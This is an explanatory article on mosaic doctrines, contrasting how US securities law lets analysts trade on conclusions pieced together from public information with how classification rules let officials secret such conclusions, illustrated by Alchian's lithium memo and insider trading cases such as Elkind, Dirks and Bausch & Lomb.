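# Mosaic doctrines in securities law and national security classification

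## What a mosaic is, and why the law treats it in two ways

Mosaic doctrines are legal rules for conclusions that somebody assembles from many pieces of information, none of which reveals the conclusion alone. In the United States, securities law, which governs trading in shares and bonds, generally lets an investment analyst trade on such a conclusion, while the rules on national security classification let an official declare one secret. Companies, courts and keepers of public records have worked with these rules for decades. Developers of AI systems now face a related choice, since a model that has read many harmless documents may be able to combine them to reach such a conclusion.

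### Alchian's lithium memo

One short study from the 1950s falls under both doctrines. Armen Alchian taught economics at the University of California, Los Angeles, and advised the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked largely for the US Air Force. The United States had exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. That device ran on liquid deuterium, which needed heavy refrigeration, so a bomb that an aircraft could carry needed a more practical fuel. RAND's economists wanted to know which metal the designers would use. When asked directly, the physicist Herman Kahn said "Can't tell you". The other physicists and engineers would not tell them either, and Alchian thought they were right not to.

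*The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) quotes Alchian's recollections of what happened next. The candidates were lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. Alchian spent about ten minutes in the RAND library looking up who produced each of them in a government yearbook, then asked the brokerage Dean Witter for the share prices of the four or five producers. A firm about to sell the government a lot of metal ought to become more valuable, and its share price might reflect that. Most of the prices did nothing remarkable, but shares of the Lithium Corporation of America climbed.

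Alchian wrote this up as "The Stock Market Speaks" and circulated it at RAND, in January 1954 by one account and the previous autumn by another. The head of RAND soon called to say that they had to suppress it. The memo is missing from the first volume of Alchian's collected works, *Choice and Cost under Uncertainty* (2006). The volume's editor, Daniel Benjamin, explains there that the original and every copy were confiscated and, as far as anyone can determine, destroyed.

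On 1 March 1954, the United States tested Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was the first American test of a bomb fuelled by lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen, so Alchian had picked the right metal. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15, still the largest American nuclear explosion.

Alchian remembered the shares going from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. Newhard checked the price lists in the *Wall Street Journal* and found that the shares began 1953 at $5.25, fell to $3.50 in mid-September and ended the year at $5.125. The big rise came in 1954. The shares were at $8.875 on the last trading day before Bravo, reached a temporary peak of $13.125 on 23 March and ended the year at $28.75. They gained 461% that year, while the other three producers that Newhard followed gained between 61% and 64%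 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, gained 43%. The shares did not reach $13 until March 1954, so Alchian seems to have confused the months before the memo with the months after it.

To check how much Alchian could have seen at the time, Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested the prices of late 1953 alone. Lithium Corp. rose by just over 20% between the start of August and the end of the year. Using a method that economists call an event study, Struby took the average return from January to July as normal, subtracted it from each later week's return and added up the differences. The total for Lithium Corp. was larger than chance would readily explain from mid-November to mid-December, except for a dip at the end of November.

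The result is sensitive to the choice of baseline. If the baseline stops in June instead of July, the total is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. If the baseline also includes the rest of 1954, little shows up before the end of March, after the bomb had gone off. The rise may also have had a more ordinary cause. On 30 November the company reported nine-month earnings of 26 cents a share, up from 3 cents a year earlier, and Struby thinks it conceivable that people who knew the figures early were already buying. The share price was a better guide than a random guess among four metals, which would have been right one time in four, but it fell well short of proof.

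Lithium's link to the hydrogen bomb was partly public. Newhard found that *Popular Science* had called it "the H Bomb metal" in 1952, while admitting that its use inside the bomb was speculation. On 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called lithium the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb and named the three companies that produced it. The Soviet Union had exploded its own lithium deuteride device the summer before. Even so, when fallout from Bravo fell on a Japanese fishing boat, American officials offered specialists to treat the crew but would not reveal what the fallout contained, because they feared the Soviets would learn about the lithium.

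So the memo was lawful investment research, but RAND treated it as a security breach. It was lawful partly because the major legislation against insider trading, as Newhard notes, came only in the 1980s. It would also be lawful today, because Alchian used a government yearbook and published share prices, which are open to everybody, and no inside information.

### Mosaic, compilation and association

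People who write about these rules often use "mosaic" for several different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

A *mosaic* is a conclusion drawn from many pieces of information, none of which reveals it alone. For example, a colleague comes to work in a suit on a Tuesday, takes two long lunches in a week and asks the payroll office how much holiday they are owed. Each of these is unremarkable, but someone who notices all three will suspect that the colleague is about to resign.

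A *compilation* is a collection of existing items. For example, a company's telephone directory lists numbers that are already on employees' business cards. It only saves people the trouble of collecting the cards, and making it requires no reasoning. In the classification rules, the word means, more narrowly, a collection of items that are each unclassified.

An *association* is a link between two items that reveals something neither reveals alone. Neither a bakery order for a forty-person cake nor the date of your birthday is revealing, but an order for that cake on that date gives away your surprise party. In government work, the typical association is between a common part and the secret project that uses it.

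In Alchian's memo, the list of producers with their share prices was a compilation, and the inference from the list was a mosaic. The inference exposed an association between a metal used mostly in greases and ceramics and the most closely guarded weapon in the country. The distinction matters in practice because a rule against compilations stops someone from handing over the list, while a rule against mosaics has to cover readers who can make the list themselves in ten minutes.

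(Lawyers also use "mosaic theory" for an argument about police surveillance, which Kerr, in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, examines: that courts should judge a long series of police observations as a whole when they decide whether it amounts to a search under the US Constitution, which is a different question.)

### Securities law: where the pieces came from

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, describes insider trading as the fraudulent misuse of material nonpublic information. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to trade, and nonpublic if it is not available to investors generally. Courts developed most of the law case by case, in decisions such as Elkind and Dirks, which both concerned analysts who had talked to company insiders.

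An analyst's job is to reach important conclusions before other people do, so banning trades based on such conclusions would abolish the job. The mosaic doctrine avoids this problem. The CFA Institute's *Standard II(A) Material Nonpublic Information* (2024), part of a professional code for investment analysts, lets them act on conclusions drawn from public information and from nonpublic information that is not material, even if the same conclusion would have been material inside information had the company told it to them directly. For example, analysts who work out from shop visits and annual reports that earnings will fall sharply next quarter may lawfully sell shares, but could not do so if the finance director had told them. Whether the trade is lawful depends on how the analyst obtained the pieces and whether any nonpublic piece was material by itself.

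The importance of the conclusion does not count against the analyst. If anything, the regulator wants analysts to draw such conclusions, since they bring share prices closer to the facts. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) bases the objection to insider trading on the source of the advantage, because a privileged few profit from their access to corporate insiders, "rather than from their skill, acumen, or diligence". On this view, an investor who loses to a harder-working rival has no grounds for complaint.

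### Classification: what the whole gives away

Classified information is information that the government has formally declared secret on national security grounds. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules. Under it, an original classification authority, an official with the power to classify something for the first time, judges how much harm unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The level is Confidential if the expected result is damage to national security, Secret if the damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage.

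The order applies the same reasoning to collections. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association that merits protection. They consider what the whole reveals and what harm could follow, even if every item came from a library or only a very clever reader would see the connection. A foreign weapons designer who learns the right fuel can use that knowledge no matter how honestly someone else worked it out.

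The public mostly encounters this doctrine through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records, subject to listed exemptions. The first exemption covers properly classified information, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains. An agency can thus withhold a record that looks trivial by arguing that somebody could combine it with others. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* traces this argument to a basic principle of intelligence gathering and quotes the legal scholar David Pozen's version: items of little or no use separately can "take on added significance" in combination.

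Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact but controversial when the government uses it to justify withholding records or silencing people. Securities law starts from the same fact but permits investors to piece information together and trade on the result.

Small changes to Alchian's story show how the two tests differ. Suppose Kahn had nodded at the word "lithium" and Alchian had bought shares because of it. Today that trade would risk an insider trading case, because the decisive piece of information would have come from someone with a duty to keep it secret. The conclusion would have been just as useful to the Soviet Union as before. Now suppose the share prices had wrongly pointed to beryllium. An investor could have traded lawfully on that conclusion, but RAND would have had no secret to protect.

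The two tests also call for different evidence. An analyst can document where the pieces came from, and the CFA Institute advises its members to save all their research for that reason. An official, by contrast, has to forecast the damage from disclosure by imagining what a reader already knows and would do next. An outsider who doubts the forecast has little to check it against. In 1954, such a forecast would have had to allow for the *Wall Street Journal* article and the Soviet test, and it is hard to say how much more damage disclosure could have done.

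The two doctrines also differ in reach. The executive order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. It plausibly covers a memo by a RAND consultant but would not cover the same memo by a stockbroker in Chicago. (Information about nuclear weapons is an exception. It falls under a separate category called Restricted Data and is treated as classified from its creation, whoever produces it.) RAND could withdraw only the memo. The yearbook stayed in the libraries and newspapers kept printing the share prices, so anyone with the same idea could have repeated the exercise. Newhard suggests trying it on foreign stock exchanges to see what other governments are buying.

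## How an analyst decides whether a combination may be traded on

Alchian used only information that anyone with a library and a broker could get. Most analysts also talk to finance chiefs, suppliers and shop managers, so they hold a mixture of public and nonpublic pieces and have more to check before they trade. If every piece is public, the analyst may trade. If some are nonpublic, the analyst next asks whether any of those is material by itself, and may still trade if none is. If one is material, whether the analyst may trade depends on how it got out. In every case, the analyst needs a record of how they reached the conclusion.

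Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans deceptive devices in securities trading, and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, issued under it in 1942, bans fraud in slightly more detail. Both are short and general, and the rule does not mention insider trading, so the analyst's checks come mostly from court opinions.

### Is each piece public?

A profit report that a company posts online and sends out as a press release is public, and an analyst may act on it before everyone has read it. A remark made to a room full of analysts is still nonpublic. In one of the CFA Institute's examples, a finance director tells a company's largest shareholders that the workforce will strike next Friday. An analyst who was in the room may not downgrade the shares until the company makes the news public. The same caution applies to information in social media groups that only members can read.

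A piece of information can be public even if it is obscure. A footnote on page 140 of an annual report is public even if only one analyst has read it. By the same reasoning, the number of shoppers in a store that anyone can walk into is also public.

### Is any nonpublic piece material by itself?

Most disputes are about whether the information is material. In 1969 National Industries, which owned 34% of TSC Industries, proposed to acquire all of TSC's assets, and a TSC shareholder called Northway complained that the document recommending the deal left out important facts. An appeals court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) replaced "might" with "would". The test now requires a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would find the fact important when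 deciding how to vote, which means that the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The justices worried that a lower standard would lead frightened managers to bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

Arithmetic alone does not settle cases under this test. An investment bank had called TSC's terms fair partly because shareholders would receive a substantial premium over the market price. Some of the payment was in warrants (rights to buy shares later), which the bank valued at about $3.50 each when their market price was $5.25. Using the lower figure reduced the premium on TSC's common shares from 22% to 2%. The appeals court thought it obvious that shareholders should have known about the lower valuation. The Supreme Court pointed out that share prices from a month earlier gave a premium of 14%, and left the question for a trial.

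In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same test under Rule 10b-5 to events that may never happen. Basic, a maker of heat-resistant materials for steelworks, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks. It then accepted an offer of $46 a share from Combustion Engineering, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The defendants argued that talks are immaterial until the parties agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule, quoting a lower court's remark that it "assumes that investors are nitwits" who cannot understand that mergers fall through. Judges should weigh the probability of the event against its magnitude for the company, looking at signs such as board resolutions and actual negotiations. NYU Law's case summary, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, describes this as multiplying probability by magnitude.

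For example, suppose a share is worth $40 if the company stays independent, and a bidder would pay $60. A 10% chance of the bid adds $2 a share, or 5% of the $40. If the company also has a 90% chance of winning a small contract worth 10 cents a share, that chance adds 9 cents, so the unlikely bid is worth about 22 times as much as the nearly certain contract. The total mix of information already available to investors also matters. If they already put the chance of a bid at 4%, the shares trade at $40.80, and learning that the chance is really 10% is worth $1.20 a share. The Court did not say how large such an amount must be to be material.

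Mosaics are possible because the test is based on what matters to a reasonable investor, who is less well prepared than a specialist. In *Is the mosaic theory as a defense to insider trading dead?*, the securities lawyer Morrical argues that a detail can help a skilled analyst without being of any use to the reasonable investor. Morrical is answering the objection that anything an analyst bothers to ask about must be important. Two cases about conversations in 1972 shaped this idea.

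#### Bausch & Lomb

Bausch & Lomb made the first soft contact lens approved for sale in the United States. Its shares reached $194.75 in January 1972 and then dropped as reports spread that soft lenses could harbour bacteria and that competitors were coming. On 15 and 16 March the chairman, Daniel Schuman, somewhat reluctantly met several analysts. He told them that sales seemed to have "flattened out", and that neither a lens for cataract patients nor a smaller starter kit for opticians would be on sale that quarter. The SEC sued, arguing that all of this was material.

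In *Securities and Exchange Com'n v. Bausch & Lomb, Inc* (Ward, 1976), the trial judge rejected most of the claim. The analysts already knew that sales had slowed. The company had expected the two delayed products to bring in $1.02 million in a quarter with total sales of $42.96 million. Ward concluded from the little guidance SEC officials had given that a company could give a skilled analyst "pieces of a jigsaw puzzle" that would mean little to an ordinary investor.

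The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld Ward's ruling in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Bausch & Lomb Incorporated* (1977). The judges also noted that analysts who had heard much the same things reacted differently. One confirmed his advice to buy, while another wanted to sell all of his firm's 72,000 shares. That man's partner, who attended the same meeting, wanted to sell a third of them and could not remember hearing about the new products. If the remarks had been material, the analysts would presumably have reacted more alike.

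Both courts did treat one disclosure as material inside information: Schuman's estimate that quarterly earnings would be 65 to 75 cents a share. David MacCallum, an analyst who had bought a pair of the lenses to try them himself, left his meeting with Schuman and told his firm he now expected 60 to 70 cents. By the afternoon, a rumour was circulating that the company had leaked this figure. Schuman, upset, telephoned MacCallum and said 70 to 80 cents was more likely, then checked with his finance staff and rang back to say 65 to 75.

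MacCallum could act on his estimate of 60 to 70 cents because he had worked it out himself, but he could not have acted on the overlapping range of 65 to 75 cents, because it came from the chairman. Another analyst, Lewis Sanders, had come to the meetings with an estimate of 75 cents when the company's secret forecast was 74. Schuman declined to comment on the estimate, Sanders's firm bought 850 shares, and the SEC did not claim that anybody had done wrong.

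The Second Circuit compared an executive's meeting with an analyst to "a fencing match conducted on a tightrope". The analysts were not much safer. Several of them, including the two who had disagreed about selling, accepted permanent injunctions before the trial, and the courts then found that those two had heard nothing material.

#### Elkind

Liggett & Myers sold cigarettes, J&B Scotch whisky and Alpo dog food. It earned 3 cents a share in April 1972, down from 30 cents a year earlier, but analysts outside the company still expected a good year. On 10 July, analyst Peter Barry telephoned the company's head of corporate communications, who confirmed that J&B sales were slowing and that a new competitor was hurting Alpo. Barry also learned that Liggett would issue a preliminary earnings statement in about a week. He could not recall the company ever issuing one before and inferred, correctly,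 that the figures would be poor.

On 17 July another analyst, Robert Cummins, asked the chief financial officer whether there was a good possibility that earnings would be down. The officer grudgingly said yes and asked him to keep it confidential. Cummins spoke to a stockbroker, who sold 1,800 shares for customers. The company published its figures the next afternoon.

Arnold Elkind bought 100 shares at $63⅜ on 12 July and eventually sold them at $38⅛, according to the trial judge, Motley, in *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers, Inc*. He sued on behalf of people who had bought in the weeks before the company published its figures. Motley held both conversations unlawful and awarded $740,000 plus about $300,000 in interest. On appeal in the same case, Judge Mansfield (1980) wrote that a skilled analyst may piece "seemingly inconsequential data together with public information into a mosaic" that reveals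 something material. The passage reads as a warning to company officers about what can happen in private meetings, but it became a protection for analysts because of what Mansfield decided next.

Barry's conversation was not material. The news about whisky and dog food was common knowledge, nobody had given him a figure, and advance word of an announcement added little. Barry drew the right inference from it on his own. Clients who held more than 600,000 shares heard his view and sold none of them. Cummins's conversation was material because it directly concerned earnings. Mansfield admitted to "considerable room for doubt", since the two analysts had sent their firms much the same message. He limited the buyers' recovery to what the stockbroker's customers had gained, which was about $9.35 on each of 1,800 shares, or less than $17,000.

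So two analysts reached nearly the same conclusion a week apart, and the company was liable only for the conversation in which an officer supplied the conclusion himself. That is a fine distinction to work by, and the CFA Institute gives analysts some further help. Information is less likely to be material if its source is unreliable, if its effect on the price is unclear, or if it is old. In one example, a fund manager's doctor, who follows the markets casually, predicts a takeover of a company whose shares the manager owns. The manager may buy more, because a reasonable investor would give almost no weight to a doctor's hunch, though the same prediction from the company's lawyer could be material.

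### Did a material piece come through a breach of duty?

Rule 10b-5 prohibits fraud, so trading on a material nonpublic fact violates it only if the trading involves deception. The leading case involved clearly material information. In 1973 a former officer of Equity Funding, an insurance company, told the analyst Raymond Dirks that the company had vastly overstated its assets. Dirks went to Los Angeles, found employees who confirmed it, and discussed it openly with clients. Five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of holdings. Dirks also urged the *Wall Street Journal* to publish the story, but its reporter did not believe that such a large fraud could have gone unnoticed. The shares fell from $26 to below $15 in two weeks, and the fraud then became public. The SEC censured Dirks for passing on inside information.

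The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the censure in *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983) and rejected the idea that everyone in the market must have equal information. The duty not to trade passes to someone who receives a tip only if the insider broke a duty to shareholders by giving it and the recipient knew or should have known. The insider breaks that duty by disclosing for personal benefit, which can be money, a reputation that raises future earnings, or the pleasure of making a gift to a relative or friend who trades. Dirks's sources wanted to expose a crime, so they had broken no duty and none passed to him.

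*Dirks* gives ordinary analysts a defence beyond the mosaic doctrine, for when a piece of information that seemed harmless turns out to have been material. It is often cited for the doctrine itself, but it was not a mosaic case. The Court remarked that Dirks's discovery "required no analysis or exercise of judgment".

*United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) extended liability to people who take information from someone other than the company whose shares they trade. James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client was planning a bid for the food company Pillsbury. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but he bought its shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. The Supreme Court held that he had defrauded his firm and its client by secretly using information they had entrusted to him. For an analyst, a supplier's employee or a paid consultant can therefore be as dangerous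 a source as a company director. A stricter rule covers tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from shareholders. Once the bidder has taken substantial steps toward an offer, SEC Rule 14e-3 bans trading on material nonpublic information from either side, without requiring proof of a breach of duty.

Epstein (2016), in *Returning to Common-Law Principles of Insider Trading After United States v. Newman*, criticises this structure as both too broad and too narrow. Epstein doubts that Rule 10b-5 should cover cases like O'Hagan's, and would leave firms to protect their secrets by contract and by suing for the profits. But Epstein would also drop the personal-benefit test, because someone who knowingly receives improperly released information is no more deserving when the insider got nothing for it. *United States v. Newman* illustrates how hard the present test is to apply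 along a chain of tips. Todd Newman, a fund manager, received Dell's earnings figures three steps removed from the employee who leaked them, and Anthony Chiasson received them four steps removed. An appeals court reversed both convictions in 2014, partly because prosecutors had not shown that either man knew he was trading on information from insiders. The court also required more than friendship as proof of a benefit, but the Supreme Court partly rejected that requirement in *Salman v. United States* (2016), where the tips had gone to a relative.

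The CFA Institute's standard forbids members to act on material nonpublic information, or to cause others to act on it, and makes no exception for information that leaked without a breach of duty. As worded, it seems to forbid what Dirks did. Members must also judge for themselves whether they may use what they learn. In one of the standard's examples, a hedge fund analyst uses an "expert network", a firm that sells conversations with specialists, to talk to the scientist who is testing a company's new semiconductor. The scientist is disappointed with the results, and the fund sells the company's stock. The analyst has broken the standard, even if everyone signed a form promising not to share inside information.

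### What record shows how the conclusion came about?

An analyst who reaches a correct and valuable conclusion shortly before an announcement looks just like someone who had a tip. The best answer to that suspicion is a file of dated work. Ward could see that MacCallum had lost faith in Bausch & Lomb before meeting Schuman on 16 March, because MacCallum's draft report of 22 February predicted sales of 11,600 starter kits for the year and his bulletin of 2 March cut this to 6,400.

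In the CFA Institute's example, an analyst named Clement covers European car makers. He talks to the company, salespeople, union leaders, currency analysts and bankers. He concludes that a new model will disappoint, that unions may resist a restructuring, that a weaker Korean won will squeeze margins, and that banks will be tougher in the next loan talks. He downgrades the shares and keeps his notes. A useful file would also record his estimate before and after each conversation, because an investigator will look for a sudden jump after a single call.

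Vollmer (2021) notes in *Explaining Dirks* that hedge funds, brokers and analysts need written procedures so that nobody mistakes the information they receive for a tip. An analyst's file is evidence only about the information in it, not about a call the analyst left out.

### Why the conclusion itself may be material

Barry's inference and Clement's downgrade were each important enough to move a stock's price, but both men were free to use them. Courts accept this because, like the SEC, they want analysts to look for information and interpret it. In *Dirks*, the Supreme Court quoted the SEC's view that efforts to "ferret out and analyze information" benefit all investors.

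Suppose a fund spends $60,000 on research, concludes that a share is overpriced, and sells 50,000 shares before the price falls by $8. It has avoided a loss of $400,000. If the law made the fund publish any material conclusion before trading on it, the price would fall first, and the fund would avoid none of the loss and would still have spent the $60,000. Few funds would pay for the next study, and overpriced shares would stay overpriced for longer. A rule based on the importance of the conclusion would also penalize analysts for good work, because it would let them trade on a vague or mistaken forecast but not on an accurate one.

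Whoever bought those 50,000 shares lost the $400,000. Mansfield answered that investors have no absolute right to know inside information, but do have a right to a market in which the people they deal with are not using confidential corporate information against them. This is convincing when the seller has spent weeks counting shoppers, which the buyer could also have done, but less so when one of the pieces came from a private hour with the chairman, which most buyers could never have had. Unease about such private access led to Regulation FD, the SEC's 2000 rule on what companies may tell selected investors.

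Only someone who did the analysis or paid for it may trade on its conclusion before it is public. Before Clement announces his downgrade on television, he tells the journalist who will interview him, and she sells her own shares. The CFA Institute treats her trade as a violation because, for her, Clement's opinion is a material fact that the public does not yet have, and she learned it only because she was interviewing him.

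### A forecast worked through

Suppose an analyst follows a clothing chain with 400 shops and 20 million shares. The chain earned $1.50 a share in the third quarter of last year, and investors expect about the same for that quarter this year.

The company's filings contain last year's accounts, the tax rate of 25%, and the debt of $800 million at 5%, or $10 million of interest a quarter. Over several weeks, the analyst visits 40 of the shops, counts the customers who leave with a bag, and finds 4% fewer than in the same weeks last year. Three cloth and clothing suppliers say in interviews that they have raised prices for all their customers by 2%. The analyst assumes that the chain's other suppliers have done the same.

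| $ million, third quarter | Last year | Forecast | Source of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 500 | 480 | Shop visits |
| Cost of goods | 300 | 294 | 60% of sales, plus 2% from supplier interviews |
| Other operating costs | 150 | 150 | Filings |
| Interest | 10 | 10 | Filings |
| Profit before tax | 40 | 26 | |
| Profit after tax | 30 | 19.5 | |
| Earnings per share | $1.50 | $0.98 | |

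A one-third fall in quarterly earnings is material under any test. The filings and shop counts are public, but the suppliers' remarks are not, so the analyst has to ask what each remark would mean to a reasonable investor. If each supplier provides 2% of the chain's goods, a 2% price rise by one of them costs the chain $120,000 a quarter, less than half a cent a share. The suppliers also described their own price lists and didn't mention the chain's orders, so they probably broke no confidence. The analyst inferred from three suppliers that all of them are raising prices. That inference may be wrong, but it is the analyst's own, and the analyst may sell.

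The forecast is also sensitive to small errors, which is part of why the law can tolerate it. If sales are down by 2% instead of 4%, the same calculation gives $1.13 a share. A finance chief who told the analyst "98 cents" would remove that doubt, and the analyst would then be in the same position as MacCallum after Schuman's call.

### The same forecast with one input changed

Suppose the analyst telephones the finance chief and says, "I have you paying $40 million in interest next year. Is that about right?" If the answer is "nearer 41", the analyst has learned something nonpublic but trivial. The extra $1 million suggests $20 million of new borrowing, perhaps to refit some shops. The courts have long allowed this sort of gap-filling.

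If the answer is "nearer 65", the analyst has to explain $25 million of extra interest, which at 5% means $500 million of new debt. Nothing in the filings would need that much money, so the analyst concludes that the chain is about to buy a rival. The chain has not announced a deal, and the finance chief has not mentioned one. Even without the deal, the figure fails the test. Last year's third quarter implies annual pre-tax profits of about $160 million, and a reasonable investor would want to know about an extra expense equal to 16% of that.

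Whether a trade would now be unlawful depends on why the finance chief answered. A chief who did so as a favour to an old friend, or in the hope of something in return, has broken a duty for personal benefit, and an analyst who realises this and trades commits insider trading. If the answer was a slip, as Schuman's was, prosecutors may have no Rule 10b-5 case under *Dirks*, although the tender offer rule might still apply to shares in the rival. The CFA Institute's standard forbids the trade either way. The Institute advises analysts to press the company to publish the information, tell only their firm's compliance staff, and do nothing with the shares in the meantime.

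The analyst asked the same question in both versions and could not have known the answer beforehand. Morrical therefore advises analysts to ask only for information that is safely immaterial and not to assume that the person at the company has applied the test correctly.

Practical Stock Investing's *doing securities analysis vs. getting inside information*, written by a former analyst, gives a harder hypothetical case. A large company is negotiating a project in China with a much smaller listed partner. The large company's finance chief corrects an interest estimate from $200 million to $250 million. At 5%, the extra $50 million implies $1 billion of borrowing, which only the project could explain, and the project might triple the partner's earning power. The analyst buys shares in the partner. The correction might mean little to the large company's shareholders, and the partner's shareholders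 could not interpret it without knowing about the negotiations. The trade is therefore a good candidate for a lawful mosaic, but the analyst had spent half an hour on other questions mainly to get this one answered. The former analyst thinks the trade would have been acceptable in 1978 but that a compliance officer would probably have refused it in later years, and thinks the same of a variant in which the analyst only sees the finance chief boarding a flight to Beijing at Tokyo's airport. Practice seems to have become more cautious than the court opinions require.

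### The United Kingdom and the European Union

European law reaches a similar result for research under different rules. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 defines inside information as precise, nonpublic information that would be likely to have a significant effect on prices. Its preamble explains that research and estimates based on publicly available data are not in themselves inside information. However, publications that the market awaits, such as the views of a well-known commentator, may be inside information until they appear. Amendments in 2024 changed when companies must announce deals still in progress but did not change this passage.

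The UK kept its own version of the regulation when it left the EU. Its older criminal statute, the Criminal Justice Act 1993, is even plainer. It counts information derived from public information as public, and allows that information may be public even if only people with diligence or expertise can acquire it. In an example from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, a train passenger who passes a burning factory and phones a broker to sell shares in the company that owns it has used public information.

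EU and UK rules differ from American ones in two ways that would matter to an American analyst. First, they do not depend on a breach of duty or a benefit to the insider. Anyone who holds inside information, and knows or ought to know what it is, must not trade, so the finance chief's innocent slip would bar the analyst from trading in London or Frankfurt. Second, uncertain events are treated differently. In *Geltl v Daimler* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice required a realistic prospect that the event will happen, and refused to lower that threshold for events with a larger effect on the price. A very small chance of a very large takeover could therefore be material in New York without being inside information in Frankfurt.

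## What companies may tell analysts, and where the mosaic defence fails

Until 2000, a company officer who told a favoured analyst the quarter's earnings early ran little legal risk. Under *Dirks*, the SEC had to show that the officer personally benefited from the disclosure, which was hard if the officer only wanted a friendlier analyst. The SEC thought the practice closely resembled insider trading. It had also seen reports that companies were shutting critical analysts out of calls and meetings, which gave other analysts a reason to avoid criticism. Its proposal to ban the practice drew nearly 6,000 comment letters, mostly from individual investors, many of whom were surprised that it was not already illegal.

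### What Regulation FD forbids

The ban, Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), took effect in October 2000. A company that gives material nonpublic information to a market professional, or to a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, must also give it to the public. If an officer discloses the information intentionally, the company must publish it at the same time, so in practice the officer may not share it privately. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company must publish promptly. Free Writings' *What's the Deal?* gives the deadline as the later of 24 hours after a senior official learns of the disclosure and the start of the next day's trading in New York.

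The SEC's staff says a disclosure can be intentional even if it was unplanned. In its example, a chief executive enters a private meeting with no plan to discuss a subject, but changes her mind during the conversation and reveals something she knows is material and nonpublic.

The rule covers directors, senior executives, investor relations staff and anyone else who regularly talks to investors for the company. It normally doesn't cover a shop manager who talks to a visiting analyst, an officer's ordinary business conversations with customers and suppliers, or disclosures to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential.

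Shareholders cannot sue over a breach of Regulation FD alone. The SEC can, but it must show that the speaker knew the information was material and nonpublic, or was reckless in not knowing. Mudd (2002), in *The Missing Piece of the Mosaic*, argues that officers still have to guess what is material, because the SEC adopted the courts' loose definition, and that they may respond by saying less. Mudd would replace that definition with a bright-line test, which the SEC had already rejected, saying that any fixed test would cover too much or too little. Officers would also know from a published threshold exactly how much they could leak.

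### Which details an officer may share

Analysts often send a company their spreadsheet model and ask for comments. In interpretation 101.03, part of the SEC's *Proxy Disclosure Enhancements Transition* (2010), the SEC's staff explains what the company may say. An officer may correct historical facts that are on the public record. An officer may also share "seemingly inconsequential data" (a phrase from *Elkind*) that a skilled analyst can combine with public information, even if the resulting mosaic reveals something material. But the officer may not use the conversation to pass on material information, "either expressly or in code".

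*Abandoning the 'Mosaic Theory'* quotes two further passages from the SEC's explanation of the rule in 2000. The first warns that a company cannot make material information immaterial by breaking it into pieces. An officer who refuses to give an earnings figure, but answers separate questions about the quarter's sales, costs, interest and tax, has still disclosed the company's earnings. The second allows a company to supply an immaterial piece even if, "unbeknownst to the issuer", it completes an analyst's mosaic. The later staff interpretation does not repeat that condition, so it is less clear whether an officer who knows exactly which piece the analyst is missing may supply it. A careful officer would treat a request for that piece as a possible attempt to get material information in code.

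Suppose the clothing chain from the earlier example publicly forecasts earnings of $1.50 a share at the start of the quarter, and an analyst then sends the finance chief a model that predicts $0.98.

| The finance chief's reply | May the chief say it privately? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Last year's tax rate was 25%, not 23%." | Yes | The rate is in the published accounts |
| "We repainted twelve shops in August." | Almost certainly | No reasonable investor would care |
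| "Your sales figure looks low to me." | No | It steers the earnings forecast without giving a number |
| "We're still comfortable with $1.50", a week into the quarter | Usually | Little has happened since the public forecast |
| "We're still comfortable with $1.50", a week before the quarter ends | Probably not | The chief now knows roughly how the quarter went |
| "No comment." | Yes | It neither confirms nor corrects the forecast |

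The two "comfortable" rows follow the SEC staff's advice on forecasts. The staff treats that phrase as a confirmation, and an analyst who gets one late in the quarter can learn from it how the company actually performed. "No comment" works only if the chief uses it consistently. If the chief normally corrects forecasts that are too high, the analyst can infer from silence that this one isn't too high.

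### Siebel and the tone of voice

Officers also communicate through tone, emphasis and facial expression. In 2003 the SEC penalised the drug company Schering-Plough because its chief executive had conveyed bad news to four investment firms partly through his demeanour. The company settled, so no court examined the SEC's theory. A court first did so in a case against Siebel Systems, a business software company. *Implicit Communication and Enforcement of Corporate Disclosure Regulation* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2021) describes that case in detail.

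On 30 April 2003 Siebel's finance chief, Kenneth Goldman, met fund managers from Alliance Capital and then attended an invitation-only dinner hosted by Morgan Stanley. According to the SEC, he sounded much more cheerful about business than the company had in public. Two Alliance managers whose funds had held no Siebel shares for about a year promptly ordered 114,200. A Morgan Stanley salesperson told a client that the bank's analyst thought "the body language was positive". The next day the shares closed about 8% higher, on nearly double their usual trading volume.

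In September 2005 the court dismissed the case, finding Goldman's words equivalent in substance to the company's public statements. For example, Siebel had already forecast higher licence sales for the coming quarter, so Goldman added little by saying that its pipeline of deals was growing. The court held that officers may give their optimistic or pessimistic impressions of public facts and need not repeat the public wording exactly. It accepted in a footnote that a wink or a nod could break the rule, but it analysed only what Goldman had said.

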